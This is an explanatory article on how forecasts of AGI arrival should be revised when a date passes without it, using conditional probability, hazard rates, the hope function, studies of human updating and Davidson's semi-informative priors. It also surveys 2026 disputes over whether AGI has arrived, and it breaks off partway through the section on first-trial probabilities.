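# The probability of AGI after a date has passed without it

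## What the question asks and the terms needed to answer it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. Nobody knows when such a system will exist, or whether one ever will, so forecasters spread their probability over many future years. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and 2030 ends without it. The forecaster must then redistribute that 40% among the 2030s, later decades, and the possibility that AGI never comes. How much should go to each depends partly on probability theory and partly on why AI progress might have fallen short.

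The reference date is the date that passes without AGI. The year 2030 is a natural choice because it is close and many people expect a lot to happen before then, and 2040 is a harder test.

A related term, transformative AI, means AI that changes the world drastically, for example by doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. It is defined by its effects on the world, whereas AGI is defined by what a system can do. The two could arrive years apart, because slow adoption might delay the effects of an AGI, and a system that falls short of AGI might still have enormous effects. In the October 2026 update of *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours thinks coming systems could speed up AI research, robotics and science enough to transform the world, whether or not anyone calls them AGI.

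### The parts of a forecast

A timeline distribution is a forecaster's set of probabilities for AGI arriving in each future year, including the chance that it never does. Adding the probabilities up to date t gives the cumulative probability, F(t), the chance that AGI arrives by then. The median is the date at which F reaches 50%. People often quote the median because it is a single year, but two forecasters with the same median can assign very different probabilities to the years after it.

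Much of that disagreement is about the long tail, the part of the distribution decades after its most likely year. The never share, which lies beyond the tail, is the probability that AGI does not arrive at all, or not within the period the forecast covers.

The last term is the hazard rate, the probability that AGI arrives in the next year given that it has not arrived already. Actuaries use the same idea for deaths. Few people die at the age of 100, because few live that long, but someone who has reached 100 has a high risk of dying within the year. Similarly, a forecaster today can think AGI is unlikely to arrive in 2045 in particular, but that it would have a good chance of arriving that year if 2044 ended without it.

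### What an empty year does to the numbers

Take an invented forecast, made at the end of 2026. It gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, 30% for 2031–2040, 15% for 2041–2100, and 15% for later or never. Finding out what it implies after an empty 2030 (a 2030 that ends with no AGI) calls for a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. The formula is short:

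(F(u) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

The chance that AGI arrives between date t and a later date u, given that it has not arrived by t, is the probability the forecaster originally gave to the years between t and u, divided by the total probability they gave to every outcome still possible after t, including that AGI never arrives. This division scales up all the remaining probabilities by the same factor, so they add up to 100% again and keep their proportions.

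If t is the end of 2030, F(t) is 40%, which leaves 60%. The decade 2031–2040 originally had 30%, so the probability of AGI in that decade, given no AGI by t, is 30/60, or 50%. If t is the end of 2040, 30% of the original probability is left, and half of that is in the years 2041–2100.

| | Forecast at the end of 2026 | After an empty 2030 | After an empty 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 40% | – | – |
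| 2031–2040 | 30% | 50% | – |
| 2041–2100 | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| After 2100 or never | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| Arrival by 2100 | 85% | 75% | 50% |
| Median | 2034 | end of 2040 | end of 2100 |

(The median of 2034 assumes that the forecaster spreads the 30% evenly over its decade.)

People who ask "what if AGI isn't here by 2030?" may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers behave differently.

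Someone asking this question may want to know whether AGI will ever arrive. The probability that it will can only fall as time passes without it, unless the forecaster was certain from the start. Each date that passes is ruled out while "never" remains possible, so "never" takes up a larger share of the remaining probability, growing from 15% to 25% and then to 50%. A forecaster who starts with a 0% probability of "never" will stay certain of AGI however long it takes.

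People who ask this question may want to know whether AGI will arrive within the next N years. That probability can rise or fall as years pass without AGI. In the invented forecast, the chance of arrival within ten years is 58% at the end of 2026. If AGI still hasn't arrived, it falls to 50% at the end of 2030 and about 8% at the end of 2040. But a forecaster who had put nearly all their probability on 2035–2045 would be far more confident in 2034 than in 2026 that AGI would arrive within ten years.

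Or they may want to know where the new median falls. It cannot move earlier, but it can move later by much more than the time that has passed. Between the end of 2030 and the end of 2040, the forecaster's median moves sixty years later. After one more year without AGI, the median is no longer before 2100, because "later or never" then has more than half of the probability.

That jump comes from a sharp fall in the hazard rate. If the forecaster spreads each block of probability evenly over its years, the hazard is 5% in 2031, climbs to about 9% in 2040, and drops below 1% in 2041. Real forecasts don't drop so abruptly, but in many the hazard declines gradually around the same time. These forecasters think the current push will probably succeed within a couple of decades, and are much less sure what would follow if it failed.

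### Whether AGI has already arrived

All of this assumes that people can tell whether AGI has arrived. In 2026, people disagreed about whether the systems they used every day were AGI.

In February 2026 *Nature* published a Comment by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. They argue that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are already AGI. Erika Johnson describes their reasoning in an article for the university. They say general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every field, because people make mistakes, misremember things and know nothing of most fields, yet nobody denies that they have general intelligence. Nor does it require a body or a humanlike brain. They sort the evidence into three tiers: ordinary literacy and conversation; expert work, such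 as gold-medal olympiad performance and PhD-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary discoveries. They think current models meet the first two standards and hardly any human meets the third.

This is a good argument against anyone who demands perfection, but it is weaker evidence that a model can do *almost all* cognitive tasks. A teenager who wins an olympiad medal can also learn an unfamiliar job over a summer, while a machine that wins one may not be able to. Chen and his colleagues would say that this standard requires a universality humans don't have. They may be right, but then they are using a looser definition, and most of the disagreement comes from that difference.

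In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026), George Musser distinguishes how general a system is from how intelligent it is, which the term “AGI” now conflates. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very intelligent. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks those models already counted as AGI because they were general. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who adopted the term early, wants a system that learns much better than humans do from much less reading, a standard no system has yet met.

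The dispute intensified on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI but would leave users to decide, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Within days Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, declared that AGI had arrived. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so, Fortune (2026) reported. Huang does have one, because OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, but that doesn't make his claim false. The larger problem is that neither man gave a definition or a test, and the field has no generally accepted test, as the AGI Society, a research association, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

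OpenAI has published two definitions of AGI. Its charter defines it as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and elsewhere the company has described it as systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to both in an interview about Astra with Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. She said that under the charter's wording, what counts as AGI depends on labour markets and regulation, and that the other wording doesn't specify which humans, smarter at what, or with which tools.

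Some of the most striking independent evidence about Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that a player must work out without instructions. Humans can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the software set-up that every model gets and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. With that second set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Only the lower score allows a fair comparison with other models, but it is still far above the 7.8% that The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the same basis.

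ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales similarly told Information Age that the test covers one part of intelligence, and that he would be amazed if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

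### How a stricter definition changes the condition

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to replace this kind of argument with a measurement. They define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they measure it by adapting psychologists' tests of people. The tests cover ten areas, including reasoning, working memory and vision. Each area counts for 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. A model with that score and full marks everywhere else would reach only 90%. These scores are older than Astra and aren't direct evidence about it, but they show how a model can excel at mathematics and still not qualify as AGI.

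Whether AGI has arrived can depend entirely on how it is defined. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on human psychometrics or efficient learning, and economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that machines were replacing workers. One author did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the result is more an illustration than a finding. Aguilera Briones also cites expert surveys in which two similar-sounding milestones have very different median dates: 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation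 of labour.

So "no AGI by the end of 2030" means different things depending on what counts as AGI. For someone who agrees with Chen and his colleagues that AGI already exists, the condition is already false. F(t) is then 100%, so the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined.

Someone who defines AGI as a score of 100% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues would learn a good deal if 2030 passed without it, because AI would still fall short on at least one ordinary human ability after several more years of heavy investment.

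If AGI means machines taking over all human labour, a year without it is weak evidence that progress has stalled, because systems might already do most office work by then. Suppose someone gives this milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, a 75% chance of arriving in 2031–2100, and a 15% chance of arriving later or never. If it has not arrived by the end of 2030, the chance of arrival by 2100 falls only from 85% to 83%.

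The definition that requires almost all cognitive tasks lies between these. As of October 2026, nobody had shown that any system met it. Astra has passed impressive tests, but they cover a limited range, and the AGI Society notes that nobody has directly evaluated it on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. 80,000 Hours, which uses nearly the same definition and updated its review after Astra's release, still considers AGI a future event and gives it a better-than-even chance of arriving by 2035.

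### Three reasons for a late arrival

After defining AGI, a forecaster has to ask why the reference date passed without it. Writers usually offer three explanations. The first is stagnation, in which money, computing power and research effort stop growing as fast as they have, so progress slows before it reaches AGI. 80,000 Hours expects this slowdown from around 2030 if AGI has not arrived by then. The second is disaster or restraint, in which an event such as a war or a ban prevents or delays an AGI that developers could otherwise have built. Statisticians would call such an event a competing risk. The third is a missing paradigm, in which AGI needs a basic method of building AI that differs from the ones developers are now scaling up and that nobody has found yet.

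The formula uses only the absence of AGI, so it scales up the probabilities for the 2030s and the 2090s by the same factor whatever the cause. Someone living in 2031 would know more and could make a better estimate. If a ban were the cause, AGI might follow within a year or two of its repeal, because the machines were nearly ready, whereas a missing idea might take five years or eighty to find.

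## The arithmetic of waiting, and experiments on how people do it

Waiting for AGI is like searching a desk for a letter that may not be in it. Each year without AGI is an empty drawer, and the never share is the chance that the letter is not in the desk. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) worked out how a searcher's hopes should change as more drawers turn up empty, and found that the students they tested mostly couldn't work this out for themselves.

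### The hope function

In their problem, you are looking for an important letter. Your assistant puts your letters in your desk 80% of the time and somewhere else the other 20%. The desk has eight drawers, and a letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of them. You open one drawer after another and find nothing. How likely is it now that the letter is in the desk? How likely is it to be in the next drawer?

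Call the starting probability L0 and the number of drawers n. Each drawer begins with an equal share of the probability, L0/n. Once you have opened i empty drawers, i of those shares are gone, which leaves 1 − iL0/n for everything still possible, including that the letter is somewhere else. The unopened drawers together hold (n − i)L0/n of that, and the next drawer alone holds L0/n. Divide each by what is left, multiply top and bottom by n, and you get:

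Chance that the letter is in the desk = (n − i)L0 / (n − iL0)

Chance that the letter is in the next drawer = L0 / (n − iL0)

This is the same division as in the formula for an empty year, with drawers in place of dates. For eight drawers and a starting probability of 80%, it gives:

| Empty drawers so far | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4/5 (80%) | 1/10 (10%) |
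| 1 | 7/9 (78%) | 1/9 (11%) |
| 4 | 2/3 (67%) | 1/6 (17%) |
| 7 | 1/3 (33%) | 1/3 (33%) |

Each empty drawer lowers the chance that the letter is in the desk, because it is a little more evidence that the assistant left it elsewhere. It also raises the chance that the letter is in the next drawer, because fewer drawers are left. The two chances are equal when only one drawer is left, because the letter can then be in the desk only if it is in that drawer.

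People do feel both that an awaited event is becoming less likely to happen at all and that it is becoming more likely to happen soon. A geneticist told Falk and colleagues about a morning when his dean had said he might phone between ten and eleven. The geneticist was using ether to put bottles of fruit flies to sleep for a few minutes at a time, and a call during an inspection would let the flies wake up and escape. By half past ten he thought the dean was less likely to call at all, yet he was more and more nervous about starting another bottle. Both reactions were right, because a call in the next few minutes had become more likely even though a call at any time had become less likely. Similarly, a forecaster in 2035 could consistently be less confident than in 2026 that AGI will ever arrive, and more confident that it will arrive within a year.

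Certainty is a special case. In a story that Falk and colleagues discuss, Sherlock Holmes has deduced that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl, and he smashes them one by one. With each empty bust, he remains 100% sure that the pearl is in one of the six, and the probability that it is in the next one rises, from one in six at the start to 100% for the last. Only finding all six empty could change his mind. A forecaster who assigns zero probability to AGI never arriving is in the same position, except that there is no final date whose passing would prove the forecaster wrong.

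A rising chance for the next drawer also doesn't mean that the later drawers were better bets to begin with. Falk and colleagues show this with a Graham Greene novel in which six party guests each pull a Christmas cracker from a barrel, and one of the crackers may contain a bomb. If the chance that there is a bomb is 50%, each guest starts with a one in twelve chance of being blown up, whatever their place in the queue. The last guest's chance rises to one in seven if the other five survive. One guest rushes to go first to avoid that higher risk, but choosing an early place doesn't improve the odds at the start of the party, because the last guest only faces the higher risk if nobody has set off the bomb before.

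### Five ways to spread a 90% belief

In 2011 a user of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, posted a question titled *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*. The user expected the chance of a takeoff, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in what AI can do, in the next ten years to keep growing for a while as technology improved. The user asked whether there is a point after which each further year without a takeoff should lower that estimate, and how many decades away it is.

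Several commenters answered with the hope function. They assumed a 90% chance that AI would eventually arrive, without defining "AI" precisely, and tried different ways of spreading that 90% over the years.

The simplest model gives AI a 90% chance of ever arriving and spreads that probability evenly over 2000–2100. The remaining 10%, the chance that AI never arrives, equals the probability assigned to about 11.1 of those years. If AI has not arrived x years after 2000, the chance that it ever will is therefore (100 − x)/(111.1 − x).

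Another commenter used a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on 2050, first with a standard deviation of ten years and then with one of 17. The commenter also tried an exponential distribution, in which AI arrives on average 50 years after 2000 but has the same chance of arriving in any year that is reached without it. Finally, the commenter divided the work into five breakthroughs that have to come one after the other, each taking ten years on average, so that the total time follows a gamma distribution.

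Here is the chance that AI ever arrives, recomputed from those assumptions, if the world reaches each date without it:

| How the 90% is spread | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2070 | 2099 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 2000–2100 | 86% | 84% | 82% | 73% | 8% |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 10 years | 90% | 88% | 82% | 17% | 0.0004% |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 17 years | 89% | 87% | 82% | 52% | 1.7% |
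| Exponential, average 50 years | 83% | 80% | 77% | 69% | 55% |
| Five steps, average 10 years each | 88% | 85% | 80% | 61% | 22% |

The commenters' figures are correct apart from small rounding differences and one error. For the narrow bell curve in 2099, the thread gives a probability of 0.00028, but the right answer is about 0.000004. The figure 0.00028 is correct for 2090, so the commenter probably wrote down the wrong year. The error hardly matters in practice, because either probability makes the arrival of AI very unlikely.

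On all five assumptions, 2030 passing without AGI lowers the original 90% only slightly. One commenter used this to answer people who mock AI researchers for earlier failed predictions, arguing that AI's failure to arrive early should reduce a forecaster's belief only a little unless the forecaster was very confident it would arrive early. That is fair, but it applies only to forecasters who left most of their probability for later. If the narrow bell curve is moved to centre on 2032, with a standard deviation of four years, belief that AGI will ever come is 86% after 2030 passes without it and 17% after 2040 does. Someone with that forecast can't dismiss the absence of AGI by 2040 on the grounds that 2040 isn't very late.

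In the table's last column, the probabilities for 2099 range from slightly better than even to practically zero, although everyone began with the same 90% and all five spreads have the same average date, 2050. The bell curves put nearly all the probability close to 2050, so a forecaster who reaches 2070 without AGI has already ruled out most of the likely dates. The exponential always leaves plenty of possible dates still to come.

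The wider bell curve is somewhat suspect because it fits only part of the survey it was based on. The survey's median dates were 2028 for a 10% chance of AI, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance. The commenter's standard deviation of 17 years fits the first two dates well, but it leaves almost no probability for the years after 2100, where the respondents put a good deal. If the 40% between 2050 and 2150 is spread evenly over that century, someone who reaches 2070 without AI would give it a 76% chance of arriving by 2150. The commenter's curve gives it only a 52% chance of ever arriving. Much of the pessimism after 2070 therefore comes from the commenter's choice of a bell curve rather than from the survey.

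One commenter was surprised that belief that AI will arrive falls faster in the five-step version, where AI needs more breakthroughs. Both versions take 50 years on average, but the five-step total varies less. A single step that averages 50 years can plausibly take 150, whereas five steps that average ten years each will rarely all be slow. The standard deviation is about 22 years for the five steps together and 50 for the single step. A long delay is therefore much stronger evidence against the five-step version, and it raises the probability of "never" further above its initial 10%.

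This calculation also uses only dates and ignores how much progress researchers have made. A real forecaster in 2070 would presumably have some idea how many of the five breakthroughs had happened. The expected wait would be ten years if four had, however long those four took, and still fifty if none had.

### Rising, constant and falling hazards

Each of these distributions implies an assumption about the hazard rate. That assumption is often easier to judge than the distribution itself.

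The desk example has a rising hazard. A rising hazard makes sense if the search is using up a limited list of places to look, so that every failure brings success closer, provided success is possible. It also makes sense if the searchers keep getting stronger. Suppose the yearly chance of AGI is 1% now and doubles every two years because it is proportional to available computing power. The total probability then passes 50% after nine or ten years, and 99% only about five years after that. On this view, a forecaster who says 10% by some date differs little from one who says 90%, because both expect AGI within a few years of that date. But almost nobody should be that sure of the growth rate, or that the yearly chance follows computing power at all, and a little doubt about either brings back a long tail.

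Even a forecaster who firmly believes the hazard is rising should expect it to fall eventually, unless they give "never" zero probability. If we use the narrow bell curve again but include the 10% chance that AI never comes, the yearly chance rises to about 9% around 2059, then falls to 4% by 2070 and 0.4% by 2080. It falls because each year without AI makes it more likely that AI will never come. By 2080 the forecaster should think AI will probably never come, even though the yearly chance would still be rising if AI were certain to come eventually.

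With a constant hazard, the time you have already waited doesn't change how much longer you should expect to wait. Falk and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary bus company, Poisson Motor Services, whose buses come at random but at a fixed average rate. If you know that such a bus is running, then after ten minutes at the stop your expected wait is as long as when you arrived. They also imagine an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has searched and may open the same one twice. Suppose her desk is the one with eight drawers and an 80% chance of holding the letter. After seven failed looks, the chance that the letter is in the desk is still 61%, compared with 33% for a methodical searcher. But her chance of finding it on the next look has fallen from 10% to under 8%, while the methodical searcher's has risen to 33%.

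AI researchers remember what they have tried, so the hazard can't be exactly constant. A constant hazard may still be a decent approximation of the wait for an insight that could come at any time, if the failures so far have ruled out only a tiny fraction of the possible ideas.

If the hazard is falling, then the longer you have waited, the longer you should expect to keep waiting. The hazard could fall because the effort is fading, as money runs out or because researchers have already tried the most promising approaches. The other reason doesn't depend on any change in the world.

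### Two worlds, one forecaster

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives equal odds to two scenarios. In the fast scenario, current methods are nearly sufficient, and AGI has a 15% chance of arriving each year. In the slow scenario, something important is missing, and the chance is 1% a year. Both yearly chances stay constant until AGI arrives, so it eventually arrives in either scenario. The forecaster's probability of AGI in 2027 is the average of 15% and 1%, which is 8%.

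Then ten years pass without AGI. In the fast world, the chance of this happening is 0.85 to the tenth power, or 19.7%. In the slow world, it is 0.99 to the tenth power, or 90.4%. The forecaster began with equal odds, so the probability of living in the fast world is now 19.7/(19.7 + 90.4), or about 18%. The chance of AGI in the next year is therefore 18% of 15% plus 82% of 1%, or about 3.5%.

| Date reached without AGI | Probability of the fast world | AGI in the next year | AGI in the next ten years |
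|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 50% | 8% | 45% |
| End of 2030 | 35% | 5.9% | 34% |
| End of 2036 | 18% | 3.5% | 22% |
| End of 2040 | 11% | 2.5% | 17% |

The hazard falls only because the forecaster is learning which world this is, not because anything has slowed down in either one. The mixture argument applies very generally, since nearly everybody is unsure how hard AGI is. It is a good reason to expect a real forecast to have a longer tail than any single story about AI would give it. The never share can be included in the mixture as a world in which the yearly chance is zero.

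How far the hazard falls depends on how different the worlds are. If the fast world's annual chance of AGI is 5% instead of 15%, the forecaster starts at 3% a year, and ten years without AGI lower that only to 2.6%, because a fast world of that sort would quite often go ten years without AGI anyway. People who expected AGI very soon should therefore revise their estimates most when it doesn't arrive, while those who gave it a modest chance in the near future can pass 2030 and 2040 with little change.

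*Intelligence Explosion* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, compares AI to a coin of unknown bias tossed once a year. It counts 56 years without AI since the field's founding conference in 1956. A coin with a 10% chance of coming up "AI" each year would produce such a run only 0.3% of the time, whereas a coin with a 1% chance would produce it more often than not. But those 56 years barely help distinguish a wait of 200 years from one of two million. Years without AI are strong evidence against yearly chances high enough that it would probably have arrived already, but they barely change the relative odds of the lower ones, so the far end of the tail keeps roughly the shape the forecaster first gave it.

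### What people do with an empty drawer

Falk and colleagues gave their problems to 61 students, 36 of them psychology undergraduates and 25 in their last year of high school. Some problems used the desk. Others used a mathematically equivalent story about a tourist waiting at a bus stop late in the evening. There was a 60% chance that the buses were still running and, if they were, a bus was equally likely to arrive in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. Every student answered one question about the long term (whether the letter is in the desk, or whether a bus will come before midnight) and one about the short term (the next drawer, or the next five minutes). On some forms they gave numbers, and on others they said only whether the probability goes up, goes down or stays the same.

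Of the 61 students, 35 saw that the long-term chance falls and 27 saw that the short-term chance rises, but only 12 got both directions right. None gave a correct set of numbers.

The wrong answers followed a pattern. On 81 of the 122 completed forms, students held something constant that should have changed. Of these students, 43 kept the overall chance constant, saying that the letter was 80% likely to be in the desk after one empty drawer, after four and after seven. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" By this reasoning, the chance of finding the letter in the next drawer is 11% after one empty drawer, 20% after four and a far too confident 80% after seven.

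In the other 38 forms, the students kept each drawer's chance at its initial 10% and took ten percentage points off the total each time one turned out empty. Their estimates therefore fell too quickly, to 70% after one empty drawer, 40% after four and 10% after seven, when the right answers are 78%, 67% and 33%.

Forecasters can make the same two mistakes about AGI. The invented forecast gave AGI a 40% chance by the end of 2030 and 85% by 2100. If 2030 passes without AGI, the correct figures are 50% for the 2030s and 75% by 2100. A forecaster who holds the overall chance constant still gives 85% by 2100. One who holds the chance per year constant crosses out the lost 40%, which leaves 30% for the 2030s and 45% by 2100. Enthusiasts may find the first mistake more tempting and sceptics the second, although no experiment here tested that.

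The students who refused to update had all taken some statistics. Falk and colleagues suggest that they treated the 80% as a property of the desk, like its colour, rather than a measure of their own knowledge. Opening a drawer doesn't alter the desk, so they saw no reason to alter the number. Their training may have made the mistake more likely. Statistics courses warn against the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a coin is "due" to land heads after a run of tails, and several students compared the drawers to lotteries or the sexes of successive babies. But coin tosses are independent, whereas not finding the letter in the first drawer changes the odds for all the others.

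Another student, taking a preparatory course in Jerusalem, solved both problems without a formula. The student pictured the 20% as two more places where the letter could be, each as likely as a drawer, which made ten places in all. After four drawers turn out to be empty, six places are left and four of them are in the desk, so the chance that the letter is in the desk is four in six.

The researchers used this trick to write a new version of the problem. The desk has ten drawers and certainly contains the letter, but two drawers are locked and the assistant has gone home with the keys. The arithmetic is the same. Of 54 students who tried it, 18 got all the numbers right. In a second survey, of 109 students in Jerusalem, 48 solved the long-term version and 73 the short-term one. With this small change to the problem, the share of correct answers rose from zero to between a third and two thirds.

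The same students then tried the bus problem, and none of the 163 solved it, though 68 of those in the second survey had just solved the matching desk problem. The researchers think the trick is harder to see with a bus, because extra time after midnight doesn't explain why the tourist is only 60% sure that the buses are running. To copy the locked drawers, you would have to imagine that a bus is certain to come by 12:20 but that the tourists will give up at midnight. The AI calculation does the same when it represents "never" as eleven extra years. This step isn't obvious, and people who can solve the desk problem may well make mistakes when the question is about dates.

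Those experiments are thirty years old and used small groups of students. But in *Waiting for the bus*, Teigen and Keren (2007) found a similar failure across 16 versions of another bus problem. In one, a bus leaves early on 10% of days and more than ten minutes late on another 10%. Fred arrives on time and waits ten minutes without seeing it. His wait rules out the other 80% of days, so he has either missed the bus or it is very late. These were equally likely to begin with, so he has a 50% chance of catching it. Most people answered 10% or 90%, using the original figures without adjusting them for the wait.

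Professional or habitual forecasters might do better, particularly if they can revise their answers as they go. In *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts*, Orr (2025) looked at 401 predictions by 39 users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, of when the Omicron wave of COVID-19 would peak in Virginia. Many users forecast repeatedly, so Orr could see what they did as their predicted date approached and the wave was still growing.

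Someone who keeps predicting the same date as it approaches must either have learned something new or be answering as though they had always expected a shorter wait. Orr gives the example of a passenger who says throughout a train journey that it will take 50 minutes in total. At minute 41, that is a reasonable answer from someone who had expected about 50 minutes all along. By minute 49, it is the answer of someone who had expected a journey of 32 minutes.

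The Metaculus users did neither consistently. Their dates and their implied expectations diverged only when the predicted peak was less than five days away, and several of the most active forecasters then moved their dates later, though by less than a fixed expectation would have required. They also seemed to respond to case counts, predicting a shorter wave when cases were growing fast, perhaps because a virus that spreads quickly runs out of people to infect, and a longer one when growth slowed. Orr calls these findings provisional, and they rest on a few people, since half of the users made three forecasts or fewer. But anyone can apply the same test to an AGI forecast. If somebody gives 2032 as their median in 2027 and again in 2031, we can ask what they saw in between that made AGI soon look more likely. Rapid progress in AI could be a good answer, but without some such evidence, the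 median should have moved later.

### Where the shape comes from

People are much better at another kind of question about waiting. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked 350 undergraduates to guess the total length or size of something from how far it had got. For example, they asked how long a man of 39 would live, and how much a film that had taken $10 million so far would take in all. They compared the typical answers with the best possible predictions, which they calculated from records of such things as real lives, films and poems.

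The best prediction depends on the shape of the distribution. Lifespans roughly follow a bell curve, with a hazard that rises with age, so a young man should expect to reach about 75, and someone of 96 should expect only a little more time. Film takings follow a power law, in which most films earn modest sums and a few earn enormous ones. The hazard falls as takings grow. The best guess for a film's total is about one and a half times what it has earned so far, so the more it has earned, the more you should expect still to come. The hazard is constant for the time that members of the US House of Representatives spend in office, so the best guess for the total is the time served so far plus a fixed number of years.

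The students' median answers closely matched the best predictions for all three, and for poems and the running times of films. For time on hold, whose true distribution is disputed, their answers fitted a power law with a multiplier of about 1.3. They expected a caller who had held for three minutes to wait one more minute, and a caller who had held for 23 minutes to wait another seven or eight. So people understand falling hazards when they have met them often enough.

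It isn't clear how much each student understood, though, because these answers are averages over many people. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?*, suspected that the accuracy came mainly from the averaging, and built simple rules of thumb to show how a crowd could look statistically sophisticated when its members weren't. That would help explain why students did so well here and so badly with the drawers. The drawer problem also requires dividing by the probability that remains, which guessing how long a cake takes to bake does not.

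Two of the less successful questions are the most useful for thinking about AGI. When asked about the reign of an Egyptian pharaoh, students correctly added a fixed number of years to the time he had already ruled, but they added too many, probably because they were thinking of modern monarchs. They believed that a typical reign lasted 30 years, which implies adding about 12, whereas the historical record implies adding six or seven. When asked about marriages, 52% of the students said that the marriage would last "forever". The researchers had to drop this question because their method relied on medians, and the median answer was no longer a number of years. Similarly, an AGI forecaster no longer has a median arrival date once their probability that AGI never arrives passes 50%.

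Griffiths and Tenenbaum could check people's answers about cakes against 619 recipes, but nobody has a list of how long different civilisations took to build AGI. One way round this is to use only the elapsed time, and the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule of this kind in 1993. If you assume that you have come across a thing at a random moment in its existence, your median guess should be that it will last as long again as it already has. For a girl of ten and her grandfather of 75, the rule gives median predictions that she will live to 20 and he will live to 150. Griffiths and Tenenbaum found that people's predictions didn't follow the rule.

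Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, explains where the rule goes wrong. If you know only that something is under way, and not how old it is, then its past and future are symmetrical. Once you learn its age, you can no longer use the symmetry to work out how much longer it will last. For that you need to know what sort of thing it is, and the rule was supposed to work without that knowledge.

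The hope function can't show which forecast is right either, but it can reveal contradictions within one. Suppose someone is 90% sure that AGI will come, and 95% sure that if it comes it will come by 2035. If 2035 passes without AGI, they have 4.5% left for a later arrival and 10% for never, so they should think AGI only 31% likely ever to come. If they insist that they would still be 80% sure, they don't really believe one of their first two numbers, and they can find that out today. But two forecasters can both do the sums correctly and still need evidence about AI to choose between their forecasts. If AGI hasn't come by 2099, the one who used the exponential curve will think it slightly more likely than not to come eventually, while the one who used the narrow bell curve will have given up on it.

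## Priors based on the years and effort already spent

A simple piece of evidence about AI is how long people have tried to build AGI without succeeding. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, worked out how much we can learn from that alone. He imagines someone who goes into isolation in 1956, the year of the field's founding conference, and once a year learns only how much research and computing power has gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI. By the end of 2020, this person has heard 64 times that no one has. Davidson asks how likely they should think AGI is by the end of 2036.

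His central estimate was 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible. By AGI he meant software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation trying to anticipate advanced AI. The estimate is a prior, a probability to hold before looking at more specific evidence such as what AI systems can do. It dates from March 2021 and shouldn't be read as a current forecast.

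### Laplace's rule of succession

These priors start from a puzzle by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the last N days. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that before the first day every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. The answer is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). You get the same result by adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the fraction of days on which the sun rose.

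Each year without AGI counts as a failure. After 64 such years, the rule gives a 65/66 chance of another failure the next year and a 1/66 chance of AGI. Multiplying the chances of failure for the next 16 years gives about an 80% chance of no AGI by 2036, or about a 20% chance of AGI by then.

Laplace's rule gives too high a probability of AGI. In 1956, when work began, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, or 99% within ten years if you count in months instead of years. Under the rule, past failure is the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year, but people in 1956 already knew that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

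### Adding a view of how hard the problem is

Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first attempt, which he calls the first-trial probability. If it is f, and n attempts have failed, then in the simplest version the chance that the next one succeeds is:

1/(1/f + n)

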